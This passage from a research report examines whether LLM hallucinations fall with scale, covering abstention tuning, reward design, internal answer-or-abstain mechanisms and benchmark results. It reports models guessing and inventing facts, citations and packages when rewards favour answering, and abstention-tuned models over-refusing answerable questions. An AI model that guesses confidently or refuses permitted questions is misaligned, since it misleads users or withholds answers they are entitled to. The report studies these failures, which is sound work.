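- With "I don't know" as the response to unfamiliar questions, it increasingly said that it did not know.
- With the same number of "I don't know" responses assigned regardless of familiarity, it abstained about as often on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones.

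Abstentions in the tuning data therefore have to match the gaps in the particular model's knowledge. A larger base model already knows more of the facts in any given tuning set, so the same examples should do less to teach it to guess.

### Guessing or forgetting

Gekhman and colleagues thought their model had probably learned a habit of answering without knowledge. In a later study, *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) point to a different cause. They reproduced the effect in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They tuned the smallest model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts and tested it on other facts it had known beforehand. Accuracy peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points. Accuracy stayed stable when the tuning set contained only known facts.

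To find the cause, the researchers taught the model which countries some invented places were in. Some had lifelike names made from parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random labels such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds perfectly. With a million invented places, the lifelike names reduced accuracy on real places by 39 points, while the random labels reduced it by at most 4.

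The researchers conclude that new facts mainly disrupt stored facts that the network represents similarly. For example, after learning that Bergadena is in Greece, the model may place Milan there too. If the model had learned to guess, or had run out of room for facts, both kinds of name should have disrupted stored facts to a similar degree.

Their theoretical account suggests that size offers some protection. The chance of forgetting a fact falls as the following ratio rises:

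m / (η × √(S/d)).

Here m is the correct answer's margin over the other answers before tuning, η is the learning rate, S is the sum of the squared overlaps between the old fact and the new ones, and d is the dimension of the network's internal representations. Larger models usually have a larger d, so the same tuning should make them forget less. The researchers use the formula to predict which conditions cause more forgetting, not how much forgetting occurs.

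One remedy, self-distillation, penalises the model if its output probabilities move away from those of an earlier copy. This reduced the loss of accuracy from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned the new facts almost as well. Training only the network's attention layers also protected old facts, but the model then learned hardly any new ones.

Forgetting and learned guessing can both contribute to errors. Forgetting lowers c because the model can no longer recall some facts, but it does not determine what the model writes instead. Kang and colleagues' results suggest that the model will answer incorrectly if its tuning examples always contained answers, and will abstain if those examples taught it to abstain on unfamiliar questions.

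### Teaching a model to abstain

As a remedy, Gekhman and colleagues took a tuning set in which half the facts were unknown and replaced the answers to the unknown questions with "I don't know". The shares below are calculated from the accuracy they report and the share of test questions each model answered.

| Response to unknown training questions | Training | c | a | i | u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
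| True answer | Stopped early | 0.430 | 0 | 0.570 | 1.00 |
| True answer | 50 passes | 0.388 | 0 | 0.612 | 1.00 |
| "I don't know" | Stopped early | 0.363 | 0.413 | 0.224 | 0.35 |
| "I don't know" | 50 passes | 0.344 | 0.444 | 0.212 | 0.32 |

With early stopping, the change removed 35 errors and about 7 correct answers per 100 questions. Longer training also did less harm, because accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer stayed at 61.8%.

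Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had already turned the idea into a general method in *R-Tuning*. They first have a base model answer every training question, then sort the questions by whether it was right. The main version keeps the true answer in each training example and adds "I am sure" if the model was right or "I am unsure" if it was wrong. A simpler version replaces the answer with a statement of uncertainty for every question the model got wrong. The table shows the simpler version's effect on a LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters, again calculated from the published accuracy and answer rates. ParaRel is a set of factual questions.

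| Test questions | Tuning | c | a | i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, same subjects as in training | Ordinary | 0.665 | 0 | 0.335 |
| | With abstention | 0.383 | 0.560 | 0.057 |
| ParaRel, other subjects | Ordinary | 0.418 | 0 | 0.582 |
| | With abstention | 0.230 | 0.698 | 0.072 |
| MMLU, same subjects as in training | Ordinary | 0.430 | 0 | 0.570 |
| | With abstention | 0.244 | 0.575 | 0.181 |

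In the first comparison, attempted accuracy was 66.5% after ordinary tuning and 87.1% after abstention tuning. But the abstention-tuned model answered only 44% of the questions, and it lost about one correct answer for every error it avoided. The sorting step probably explains this. The base model got 41.5% of these questions right, and ordinary tuning raised that to 66.5%, so the model could learn to answer many of the questions it had first got wrong, but abstention tuning taught it to decline them.

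The tendency to refuse carried over to other tests. On three sets of unanswerable questions, such as how long a nonexistent animal lives, the main version of the 13-billion-parameter model refused 96% to 98%. The same model with ordinary tuning refused 2% to 12%, even though the prompt allowed it to refuse. But these sets contained no answerable questions, so a model that refused everything would have had a perfect score.

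R-Tuning needs the right answer to every training question. In *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) instead used the average log-probability a model gave to the words of its own answer. They tuned the model to say "I'm not sure" on the training questions where this average was lowest and to repeat its own answer on the rest. On 700 trivia questions, six Llama and Qwen3 models tuned this way made about as many errors as models tuned with correctness labels, when both answered a similar share of the questions.

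The Llama results suggest how scale and abstention tuning combine. The last three columns are calculated from the published error rates and the share of questions each model answered.

| Parameters | Wrong answers before tuning | c | a | i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 70.7% | 0.117 | 0.81 | 0.073 |
| 3 billion | 59.4% | 0.232 | 0.72 | 0.048 |
| 8 billion | 44.5% | 0.318 | 0.62 | 0.062 |

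As model size increased, correct answers nearly tripled, avoidance fell, and errors stayed at 5% to 7%, so larger models mostly replaced avoidance with correct answers. This is what we would expect of models that can abstain if scale adds knowledge, although the evidence comes from three sizes with one training run each. Asaria and colleagues also chose each model's threshold so that the model would answer about as many questions as its label-trained counterpart.

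The method greatly reduced the share of questions the models answered. Even the largest Llama model answered only 38%, and the smallest Qwen3 model answered 8%. The method also fails to detect wrong answers that a model gives with high confidence, and the tuning trains the model to repeat them.

### Reinforcement learning and lost calibration

After supervised tuning, developers often use reinforcement learning, which rewards some of the model's own responses. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave a well-known early sign that this can worsen calibration. On MMLU questions, the pre-trained model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, but the match was much worse after post-training. Poor calibration makes a confidence threshold less reliable, since answers given with 90% confidence may be right far less often than that, though it doesn't by itself make any answer wrong.

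When nobody can check every response, developers often train a second network, called a reward model, to score them. These scores can also be guesses. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to judge whether an answer was true, using unfamiliar examples that were all true. As test questions became less familiar, these reward models increasingly rated false answers as true. Reinforcement learning with such a reward model would strengthen false claims on the subjects least familiar to it. The researchers found that overrating answers does more harm than underrating them. When they trained reward models not to overrate unfamiliar answers, the language models trained with those reward models wrote more accurate biographies and plot summaries.

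Reasoning models often learn from problems with answers that a program can check. This avoids the need for a reward model but risks making the models less likely to abstain when they should. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models they were built from. The reasoning models were a 70-billion-parameter Llama model tuned by DeepSeek and s1.1, which is based on Qwen 2.5 32B. On questions that called for abstention, the reasoning models abstained 24% less on average.

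The loss extended to mathematics and science, the fields that reasoning training concentrates on. The researchers had deleted the information before the final sentence in some of these questions. The reasoning models often invented the missing facts, and sometimes gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning. Allowing the models more reasoning raised accuracy on solvable problems but generally made them worse at abstaining.

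Both models learned to reason by imitating written examples, so they are not direct evidence about reinforcement learning. Tülu 3, a set of open models, provides better evidence because its developers released a copy after each stage of tuning. Tuning as a whole improved abstention over the Llama 3.1 base model on most kinds of question, but not on those that lacked necessary context. The final stage, reinforcement learning on checkable answers, made abstention worse. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) also found weaker abstention in reasoning models.

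In Kirichenko and colleagues' tests, more accurate models were not reliably better at abstaining, and model size had almost no effect on abstention. Models that were more accurate on school mathematics were also better at recognising when a problem lacked information. But on questions about events after a model's training, the more accurate models tended to abstain less.

### Rewards that count three outcomes

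Kang and colleagues tested whether Llama 2 7B guesses less when its reward penalizes wrong answers more than abstentions. In both versions of the reward, a correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. Abstaining lost 3 points in one version and scored zero in the other.

When abstaining costs 3 points, the average reward per question is

2c − 3a − 3i = 5c − 3,

because a + i = 1 − c. This reward depends only on accuracy. When abstaining scores zero, the average is

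2c − 3i.

The penalty for a wrong answer is then 1.5 times the reward for a correct one (k = 1.5), so by the earlier rule the model should answer only if it is more than 60% confident.

Suppose a calibrated model is 90% sure of its answers to 50 questions, 50% sure on 20 and 10% sure on 30. Under the reward that penalises abstention, it should answer every question, which gives c = 0.58 and i = 0.42. Under the other reward, it should answer only the 50 it is 90% sure of, which gives c = 0.45, a = 0.50 and i = 0.05.

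The trained models behaved as this calculation predicts. On familiar questions, both models favoured the right answer. As questions became less familiar, the model that lost points for abstaining guessed more often, while the other abstained more often. Only the reward for abstaining differed between them, so this experiment tests the effect of incentives directly, unlike Kalai and colleagues' argument from benchmark scoring. But it used only one size of model, so it can't show whether incentives matter more than scale.

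TruthRL, a training method from 2025, uses a simpler reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The average reward is c − i, the share of questions answered correctly minus the share answered incorrectly. Answering therefore has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being correct is above 50%.

A reward can also score stated confidence. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani and colleagues have a model give an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right and −q² if it is wrong. For an answer with a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

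p × (1 − (1 − q)²) − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q².

The expected reward is highest when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its true confidence. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.01 on average if the model states 10% confidence, but −0.63 if it states 90%. At the best q, the expected reward is p², so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. This reward doesn't create abstentions, but users or developers can use the stated confidence to decide which answers to withhold.

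### How a network settles on an answer

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but often don't abstain on the unsolvable ones. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of the network responsible for this behavior in ten instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

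They measured each model's preference just before it wrote its first word. A network gives every possible next token a score called a logit. The commit-abstain margin is

Δ = (highest logit among tokens that begin an answer) − (highest logit among tokens that begin an abstention).

If Δ is zero or more, the model leans towards answering. In 97.6% of cases, the sign of Δ matched whether the model then answered. Δ was usually lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, but on average it was still zero or more for 27% of the unanswerable ones.

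The margin is approximately a sum of contributions from the network's components, so the researchers could test which ones matter. They attached an adjustable gate to each component and trained the gates to separate answerable from unanswerable questions, while pushing all of them either open or shut. They counted a component as important if its gate resisted this push, and a median of 5.2% of components met that criterion.

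Components that promote answering were generally concentrated in earlier layers. Those that promote abstention acted later and were often too weak to reverse the preference for answering. When the researchers greatly strengthened the answering components, the models almost stopped declining answerable questions, but greatly strengthening the abstention components did not stop the models from answering unanswerable ones.

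*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Some internal features favour declining by default, and features that respond to familiar names suppress them. If the model recognises a name but lacks the relevant fact, the suppression can still happen and the model makes up an answer. The effect of scale on such errors is hard to predict, because a larger model recognises more names but has also learned more facts about each one. The default to decline seems to conflict with Nguyen and colleagues' finding that the preference for answering builds up first, but both accounts may be right, since the studies used different models and kinds of question.

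In all five model families that Nguyen and colleagues studied, Δ separated answerable from unanswerable questions better in the larger model than in the smaller one, but the resulting decisions improved less in most families. From the 3-billion to the 8-billion Llama model, for example, AUROC rose from 0.69 to 0.78, but the share of correct decisions rose only from 62% to 65%. A larger model can therefore have better information about whether a question is answerable and still answer when it should abstain. The study covers only unanswerable questions, so the same components may not explain wrong answers to questions that have an answer.

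### Whether larger models take more work to correct

If scale made errors more stubborn, developers would need ever more tuning to remove them. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, measures how the compute needed to correct a model, B, grows with its number of parameters, N, and fits

B = a × N^α,

where a is a fitted constant (not the avoidant share). An exponent α below 1 means that the work grows more slowly than the model.

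Canale tuned seven Qwen2.5 base models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on two-option TruthfulQA questions until they chose the false option at most 10% of the time. The compute needed scaled as parameter count to the power −0.05 (95% interval −0.39 to 0.22), so it hardly changed with size. Each training example takes more compute in a larger model, but a model ten times larger needed only about one eleventh as many examples.

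However, the larger models made fewer errors before tuning. The smallest chose the false option 53% of the time and the largest 12%, which was already close to the target. (Lin and colleagues had seen the opposite trend in GPT-3 and other early models.) When Canale instead measured the compute needed to halve each model's own starting error rate, the exponent was 0.57, compared with 0.09 for the original target measured the same way. The interval for 0.57 ran from 0.10 to 1.00, so the compute needed might grow almost as fast as model size.

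A repeat with Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters also gave an exponent below 1 for the original target (−0.53). But when Canale left out the smaller Qwen2.5 models, the exponent rose, reaching 0.63 when only models with at least 7 billion parameters were included. The trend may therefore not continue in much larger models.

This study has a single author and uses low-rank tuning, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. The models may also have partly adapted to the two-choice format, which doesn't allow abstention, so every corrected error becomes a correct answer. No one has measured how the downsides of teaching abstention change with model size.

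### The cost of too much abstention

A fall in i has to be weighed against the correct answers lost. If an error again subtracts k times as many points as a correct answer adds, abstention tuning raises the total score only if k is greater than the number of correct answers lost for each error avoided. The table gives this break-even penalty for some of the experiments above, in points per 100 questions. The Llama row compares the tuned and untuned models, assuming the untuned model answers every question.

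| Experiment | Correct answers lost | Errors avoided | Break-even k |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-S, "I don't know" labels, stopped early | 6.7 | 34.6 | 0.19 |
| LLaMA-13B, ParaRel, other subjects | 18.9 | 51.0 | 0.37 |
| LLaMA-13B, MMLU, same subjects | 18.5 | 38.9 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, label-free tuning | 23.7 | 38.3 | 0.62 |
| LLaMA-13B, ParaRel, same subjects | 28.2 | 27.8 | 1.02 |

If an error does as much harm as a correct answer does good (k = 1), four of the five models score higher with abstention tuning and the fifth scores about the same. On a benchmark that counts only correct answers (k = 0), all five score lower. Abstention tuning also helped least where ordinary tuning made the model most accurate. As models learn more, they make fewer errors that abstaining could prevent, and a crude rule for abstaining will suppress more correct answers.

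Making a model more cautious on all questions is also a poor trade-off. When Nguyen and colleagues moderately strengthened the abstention components, the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered fell from 29.6% to 19.7%, but the share of answerable questions that they declined rose from 32.0% to 41.5%. A small separate network that took the components' activity as input made the right decision 12.2 percentage points more often than the models did, and it declined only 12.7% of the answerable questions.

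## Whether the more accurate models of 2025 and 2026 make fewer errors

The experiments on tuning changed one thing at a time, mostly in small models. The models that companies released in 2025 and 2026 differ in size, training text and tuning, so comparing them reveals less about causes, but it shows how these differences together affect errors.

If scale turns avoidance into error, the conditional error rate u should rise with accuracy and keep errors high. If scale adds knowledge and self-knowledge, errors should fall as models grow, with u steady or falling. If incentives set the error rate, models with equal accuracy should make very different numbers of errors, depending on how their developers trained them.

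### AA-Omniscience in November 2025

AA-Omniscience suits this test because its results include a measure very close to u and its instructions invite models to abstain. Jackson and colleagues used GPT-5 to write 6,000 questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. They tried the questions on models from many laboratories to make sure the final set was hard. Each question has a short, exact answer, and models have no search tools. With p for the share of partially correct answers, the three main measures are:

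- accuracy = c
- hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)
- Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i)

Multiplying the hallucination rate by 1 − c gives the plain error rate, as in the last column.

| Model, November 2025 | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% |
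| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku had by far the lowest accuracy of the four and made the fewest errors. GPT-5, at 39% accuracy, would have needed a hallucination rate of about 36% to make as few errors. Grok 4 and GPT-5 were equally accurate, but GPT-5 gave about ten more wrong answers per 100 questions. Only three of the 36 models gave more right answers than wrong ones.

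Among models with published weights, accuracy rose clearly with the number of parameters, but the hallucination rate did not reliably fall. Llama 3.1 405B had a hallucination rate of 51%, which Jackson and colleagues say is why it ranked above larger Kimi K2 models. Some small NVIDIA models also ranked above others of similar or larger size.

This finding is consistent with larger models making fewer errors than smaller ones, because higher accuracy still means fewer errors when u is unchanged. If the hallucination rate has no consistent relation to size, then scale reduces errors by increasing what a model knows, and something else determines what the model does when it doesn't know the answer.

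### The October 2026 version

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy to distinguish between models. The following figures for the new version are from its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, as of about the start of November.

| Model, version 1.1 | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, share of all questions | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68% | 69% | 22% | 46 |
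| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 59% | 11% | 5% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | at most 48% | 4% | 2% to 4% | at most 46 |

The page gives the accuracy and index for Claude Fable 5.1, the index and hallucination rate for Gemini 4 Carbon, and only the hallucination rate for Gemini 4 Argon. The other numbers follow from the formulas. (Argon is not among the top three on the index, so its index cannot exceed the 46 of the third-placed model.)

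Claude Fable 5.1, from Anthropic, had the highest accuracy of any model on the page. When it did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer about two-thirds of the time. It made more than four times as many errors as Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which was nine points less accurate. Claude Fable 5.1 scores higher than Gemini 4 Carbon only if each wrong answer loses less than about half a point.

A year earlier, the two companies' positions were reversed. Anthropic's models had the three lowest hallucination rates on the first version of the benchmark, and the rate for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was about three times that of Claude 4.5 Haiku. Accuracy alone cannot determine u if a developer's models can move from one end of the ranking to the other within a year while accuracy rises at both companies. The most likely cause is a change in training, but the benchmark results don't show what either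 company changed.

Scores from the two versions are not comparable. Artificial Analysis warns that most models score lower on version 1.1 because of the new question set. The hallucination rate should be less affected than the other measures. Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right and 100 wrong, and abstains on 300. Removing 200 of the questions it got right lowers its accuracy from 60% to 50% and raises its error rate from 10% to 12.5%, but leaves its hallucination rate, u, at 0.25.

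The new set is harder for most models, so accuracy has probably risen more since 2025 than the raw scores show. Memorised test questions probably don't explain the gain. Artificial Analysis has published a tenth of the questions, and across 86 models the average index on those differed by only 0.2 points from the index on the private ones.

### Equal knowledge, different errors

If two models have the same accuracy, any difference in their error rates comes from u, because i = (1 − c) × u. Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) report results for such a pair in *KGHaluBench*. They picked random entries from Wikidata, such as people, businesses and paintings, and asked 25 models for a short overview of each that included three particular facts. Their program first checks whether a response abstains and, if not, whether it describes the right thing. The table counts a response as correct if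 it passes the second check. The shares are calculated from the published rates.

| Model | c | a | i | u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 0.388 | 0.025 | 0.587 | 0.96 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.388 | 0.312 | 0.300 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 0.554 | 0.379 | 0.068 | 0.15 |
| gpt-oss, 20 billion | 0.222 | 0.559 | 0.218 | 0.28 |
| gpt-oss, 120 billion | 0.472 | 0.389 | 0.139 | 0.26 |
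| GPT-5-mini | 0.465 | 0.497 | 0.039 | 0.07 |
| GPT-5 | 0.826 | 0.101 | 0.074 | 0.42 |

Gemma 2 and the smaller Llama 3.1 have almost the same number of parameters and recognised the same share of entries, but Gemma 2 made nearly twice as many errors because it hardly ever abstained.

The other rows compare models within a family, and the results differ across the three families. The larger Llama 3.1 model recognised more entries and abstained slightly more often, so its errors fell by more than three quarters, which is the pattern self-knowledge should produce. In OpenAI's open gpt-oss family, u hardly changed, and errors fell because the larger model described more entries correctly. GPT-5 abstained far less than GPT-5-mini and its error rate nearly doubled, but it also correctly described about ten more entries for every extra error.

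The last comparison is the least certain, because the program's first check agreed with human judges only 79% of the time and the two error rates are 3.5 points apart. The check also doesn't cover details. Among responses that passed it, models with 8 to 32 billion parameters omitted or got wrong about 52% of the requested facts, and the larger commercial models about 27%. Larger models rarely confused one painting with another, but they often got a painting's date or owner wrong.

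### Long answers with citations

Most chatbot answers are longer than a name or a date. For *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) wrote 950 opening questions on legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and had another model add two follow-up questions to each conversation. Models had to cite a source for every factual claim. An automatic judge looked up the sources, including full papers, and marked a claim as a hallucination if the source did not exist or did not support it. For programming, the judge marked a whole response as a hallucination if it contained an invented package, function or installation command.

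| Hallucination rate | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 Haiku | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Claude 4.5 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 77.3% | 63.5% | 52.8% | 67.1% | 51.8% | 44.8% |
| Research | 96.9% | 92.6% | 91.1% | 92.9% | 87.3% | 84.0% |
| Medical guidelines | 95.3% | 92.7% | 92.8% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 85.6% |
| Programming | 71.0% | 54.7% | 50.3% | 62.5% | 37.2% | 25.7% |
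| Average | 85.1% | 75.9% | 71.8% | 79.5% | 65.6% | 60.0% |

The error rate fell with almost every increase in scale in both model families, which supports the view that scale reduces errors. It fell a lot in law and programming but only a little in research and medicine, where a claim has to match the details of a particular document.

For the three fields with citations, this rate is i/(c + i), where each claim counts as an attempt. It equals 1 minus attempted accuracy, so it does not measure whether a model avoided claims it was unsure of. It is also strict, because a true claim with the wrong citation counts as a hallucination. In a check of about 120 claims, the judge agreed with human annotators on 88% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim.

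Claude 4.5 Haiku was the most cautious model on AA-Omniscience in 2025 but had the highest rate in its family here, so caution on short questions evidently does not guarantee caution in long answers. AA-Omniscience encourages models to abstain, whereas these prompts ask for long answers with facts and citations.

Access to a search engine helped more than any increase in model size. It halved the average for Claude 4.5 Opus, to 30.2%, and lowered the average for GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched on from 53.8% to 38.2%. With search, both models invented sources much less often, but their answers still often went beyond what their sources supported.

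### Things that do not exist

When a question has no correct answer, knowledge can reduce errors only by helping the model recognise that there is none. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, built such questions by recombining parts of real names. Their 62,000 invented names include "entermolecule chemistry" and the "Octave of Florian". To exclude real names, they discarded any that appeared in a collection of more than 2 trillion tokens. They then asked models whether the thing exists, what it means, and when and where it originated. Any response that does not abstain counts as a hallucination.

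The table averages the four kinds of question for each model.

| Model | Invented terms | Invented events, works and places |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 15.3% | 27.5% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 7.2% | 19.3% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 5.3% | 12.6% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 4.1% | 9.9% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 9.6% | 27.0% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 11.3% | 5.1% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 22.3% | 21.0% |

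Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors up to 14 billion parameters, but the 32-billion-parameter model did about as badly as the smallest on invented events, works and places. The larger Llama model did much worse than the smaller one, except when asked directly whether a term exists. A reversal this abrupt is hard to attribute to size alone, and may reflect differences in how the developers tuned each model.

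The smaller Llama model's low error rate may also come partly from a general tendency to abstain, which would make it give fewer correct answers to ordinary questions. Jung and Gonen found that it was among the models that abstained relatively often on real, common concepts too. Abstaining responses can also contain errors. Of the 64 that the researchers checked by hand, 17% contained false information about something related.

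In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) tested the same weakness in programming. They wrote 270 requests that a model cannot properly fulfil as stated, and 91 similar ones that it can. Some of the impossible requests break a mathematical result, such as a demand for exact counting in too little memory. Others name a package or feature that does not exist. They tested 17 models with published weights, ranging from 6.7 billion to 671 billion parameters. On the impossible requests, the models wrote code based on something false 54% of the time and refused 31% of the time. The other responses were sound without being refusals, such as those that corrected a misspelled package name.

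| Rate of false code | Up to 7 billion | 14 to 32 billion | 80 billion or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical impossibilities | 84% | 49% | 32% |
| Plausible but non-existent packages and features | 88% | 71% | 61% |
| Non-existent JavaScript and Rust packages only | 100% | 90% | 85% |

The rank correlation between model size and error was −0.71 for theoretical impossibilities and −0.47 for invented packages and features. The second correlation could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.059). DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model, wrote code for all the non-existent JavaScript and Rust packages.

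These size groups mix model families and release years, so comparisons within a family are more informative. The two gpt-oss models had the same overall rate, 46%. The larger did slightly better on theoretical impossibilities (26% compared with 30%) and no better on plausible inventions (80% compared with 79%). Both are mixture-of-experts models, with 5.1 and 3.6 billion active parameters, so they differ less in compute per token than their total sizes suggest. In the Qwen2.5-Coder family, the rate fell from 69% at 7 billion parameters to 37% at 32 billion, while refusals rose from 18% to 48%.

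The models' failure to refuse impossible requests brought no benefit on ordinary work, since only one of 1,547 responses was a refusal of a request the model could fulfil. A model could therefore refuse many more impossible requests before it became a nuisance to its users.

### Why the type of question changes the size trend

Whether the larger gpt-oss model makes fewer errors than the smaller one depends on what they are asked. It made about a third fewer errors on Wikidata entries, but just as many on impossible programming requests.

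Ordinary facts appear in the training text, and a larger network can store more of them. A model can also learn that some problems are theoretically impossible to solve. Textbooks state that no program can decide for every program whether it will halt, and a model that has learned this can apply it to a request it has never seen.

Sixteen of the 17 models wrote code for "dotenv-vault-lite", a JavaScript package that does not exist. Nothing in the training text states that it doesn't exist, so to reject the name, a model has to infer that a real package would have appeared there. That inference is hard for JavaScript, whose public collection is huge and full of names made from the same few words, and easier for a standard library with a fixed list of contents. This probably explains why the models used 94% of the invented JavaScript packages but only 33% of the invented Java features. Larger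 models have learned more real packages, but they have also learned more about what package names look like, which may make a plausible invented name harder to reject.

Obviously odd requests caused far fewer problems. Dasu and colleagues report that models caught 86% of misspelled names of real packages. A misspelling resembles one real name that the model has learned well, so the model can correct it, whereas a well-formed invented name has no such match.

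Questions about real but obscure things can be harder still. Fan and colleagues asked short questions about invented artworks and papers, and about real ones that few people know. Models abstained more on the invented items and made more errors on the obscure ones. The researchers suggest that an obscure item has left enough of a trace in the training text to make a guess worthwhile. This follows from Kalai and colleagues' argument, because a guess about something real has some chance of earning a point. A test that uses only invented items could therefore make a model look more cautious than it is in ordinary use.

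Error rates also depend on how a question is worded. The six models that Jung and Gonen tested on their full set made errors on 16% of questions about whether something exists and on 33% of questions about its meaning, which presuppose that it exists. In the programming study, models wrote false code for 43% of impossible requests phrased as a learner's question and for 64% of those phrased as a routine documentation task.

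Sometimes a question leaves out information needed to answer it. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, removed the main subject from 142 factual questions, so that "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Across five open models, correct answers fell from 60% to 32%, and requests for clarification or refusals rose to 34%. Wrong answers stayed between 34% and 39%. The models asked for clarification at almost the same rate as one another, although they came from four developers.

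Some of the apparent conflict over scale therefore comes from the choice of test. Benchmarks of answerable facts mostly measure 1 − c, which falls as models get larger, while benchmarks of questions about made-up things measure only u, which shows no consistent trend with size.

### Compute spent at answer time

Developers can also use more compute when a model answers. Users or programmers can often set the length of a reasoning model's chain of thought, the text it writes before answering. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) varied this setting in 14 reasoning models on three sets of factual questions, including SimpleQA, without search tools. The researchers told most of the models to answer only when sure, but dropped this instruction for GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4, which declined more than 80% of the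 questions when given it.

Longer reasoning did not consistently improve accuracy, and it often increased errors. On SimpleQA, the share of wrong answers rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b. At gpt-oss-20b's highest reasoning setting, 95% of the new errors were on questions it had declined to answer at the lowest. In one chain of thought, the model began with "maybe in 2005", added invented details to support the guess, and ended up fairly sure of the year.

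The reverse happened with xAI's Grok-3 mini. Its error rate fell by 4.4 points, and it abstained on 93% of the questions it stopped getting wrong. In both cases, more computing changed how often a model tried to answer much more than it changed how many questions the model could answer correctly.

This is the clearest recent example of avoidance turning into error, because the researchers used the same network in both conditions and followed each question from one to the other. But it concerns compute at answer time, whereas Zhou and colleagues' claim is about training.

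Models still make fewer errors with some reasoning than with none. A little reasoning raised GPT-5's accuracy on SimpleQA from 20.1% to 41.4% and cut its error rate from 24.5% to 14.9%. Fan and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-5.2 on legal questions, where the hallucination rate was 46.4% without reasoning, 28.8% with a little, and 33.5% and 25.7% at the two higher settings.

Zhao and colleagues explain the limit with a bound from information theory, which takes three steps. First, a model that reasons without outside help only reworks what its network already contains. Its output can therefore hold no more information about the correct answer than the network does. Call that amount I, in bits. Secondly, if a question has m equally likely answers, a standard result called Fano's inequality limits accuracy to

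c ≤ (I + 1) / log₂ m.

Thirdly, every attempted answer is either right or wrong. If r is the share of questions the model answers, its error rate is r − c, so

i ≥ r − (I + 1) / log₂ m.

For birthdays, m is 365 and log₂ m is about 8.5. Suppose a model knows 35% of the birthdays it is asked for and nothing about the rest, which gives an average I of about 3 bits. Its accuracy cannot exceed 47%, however long it reasons. If it answers 95% of the questions, at least 48% of its responses are wrong. If it answers half of them, the minimum is 3%.

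The bound is loose. It would allow a model with no information an accuracy of 12%, although random guessing would be right only 0.3% of the time. It also applies only to facts that a model cannot work out from others. Training on more facts, or training a network that can store more of them, can raise I and therefore the ceiling on accuracy, but the mathematics does not determine the answer rate r, which depends on the model's behaviour.

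Outside information also raises the accuracy a model can reach. On a set of hard research questions, longer reasoning with a search tool raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut its errors from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, nearly 20 times as much reasoning left accuracy unchanged and increased errors by more than 10 percentage points.

Compute had a better effect on errors when the researchers used it to draw 15 answers per question and take the most common response. Errors fell in all five models they tried, by 8 points in GPT-5-mini, again mostly because the models abstained more. If a model's separate attempts disagree or include "I don't know", a majority vote can reflect that uncertainty, whereas the model may lose it over a single long chain of thought.

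### Errors on easy questions

In Zhou and colleagues' study, no LLaMA model reached 60% correct on even the easiest questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark, tests whether this problem persists. It consists of 544 short tasks that most people can do, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them. The tasks come in groups of four close variants. The researchers ran each task repeatedly on 18 models.

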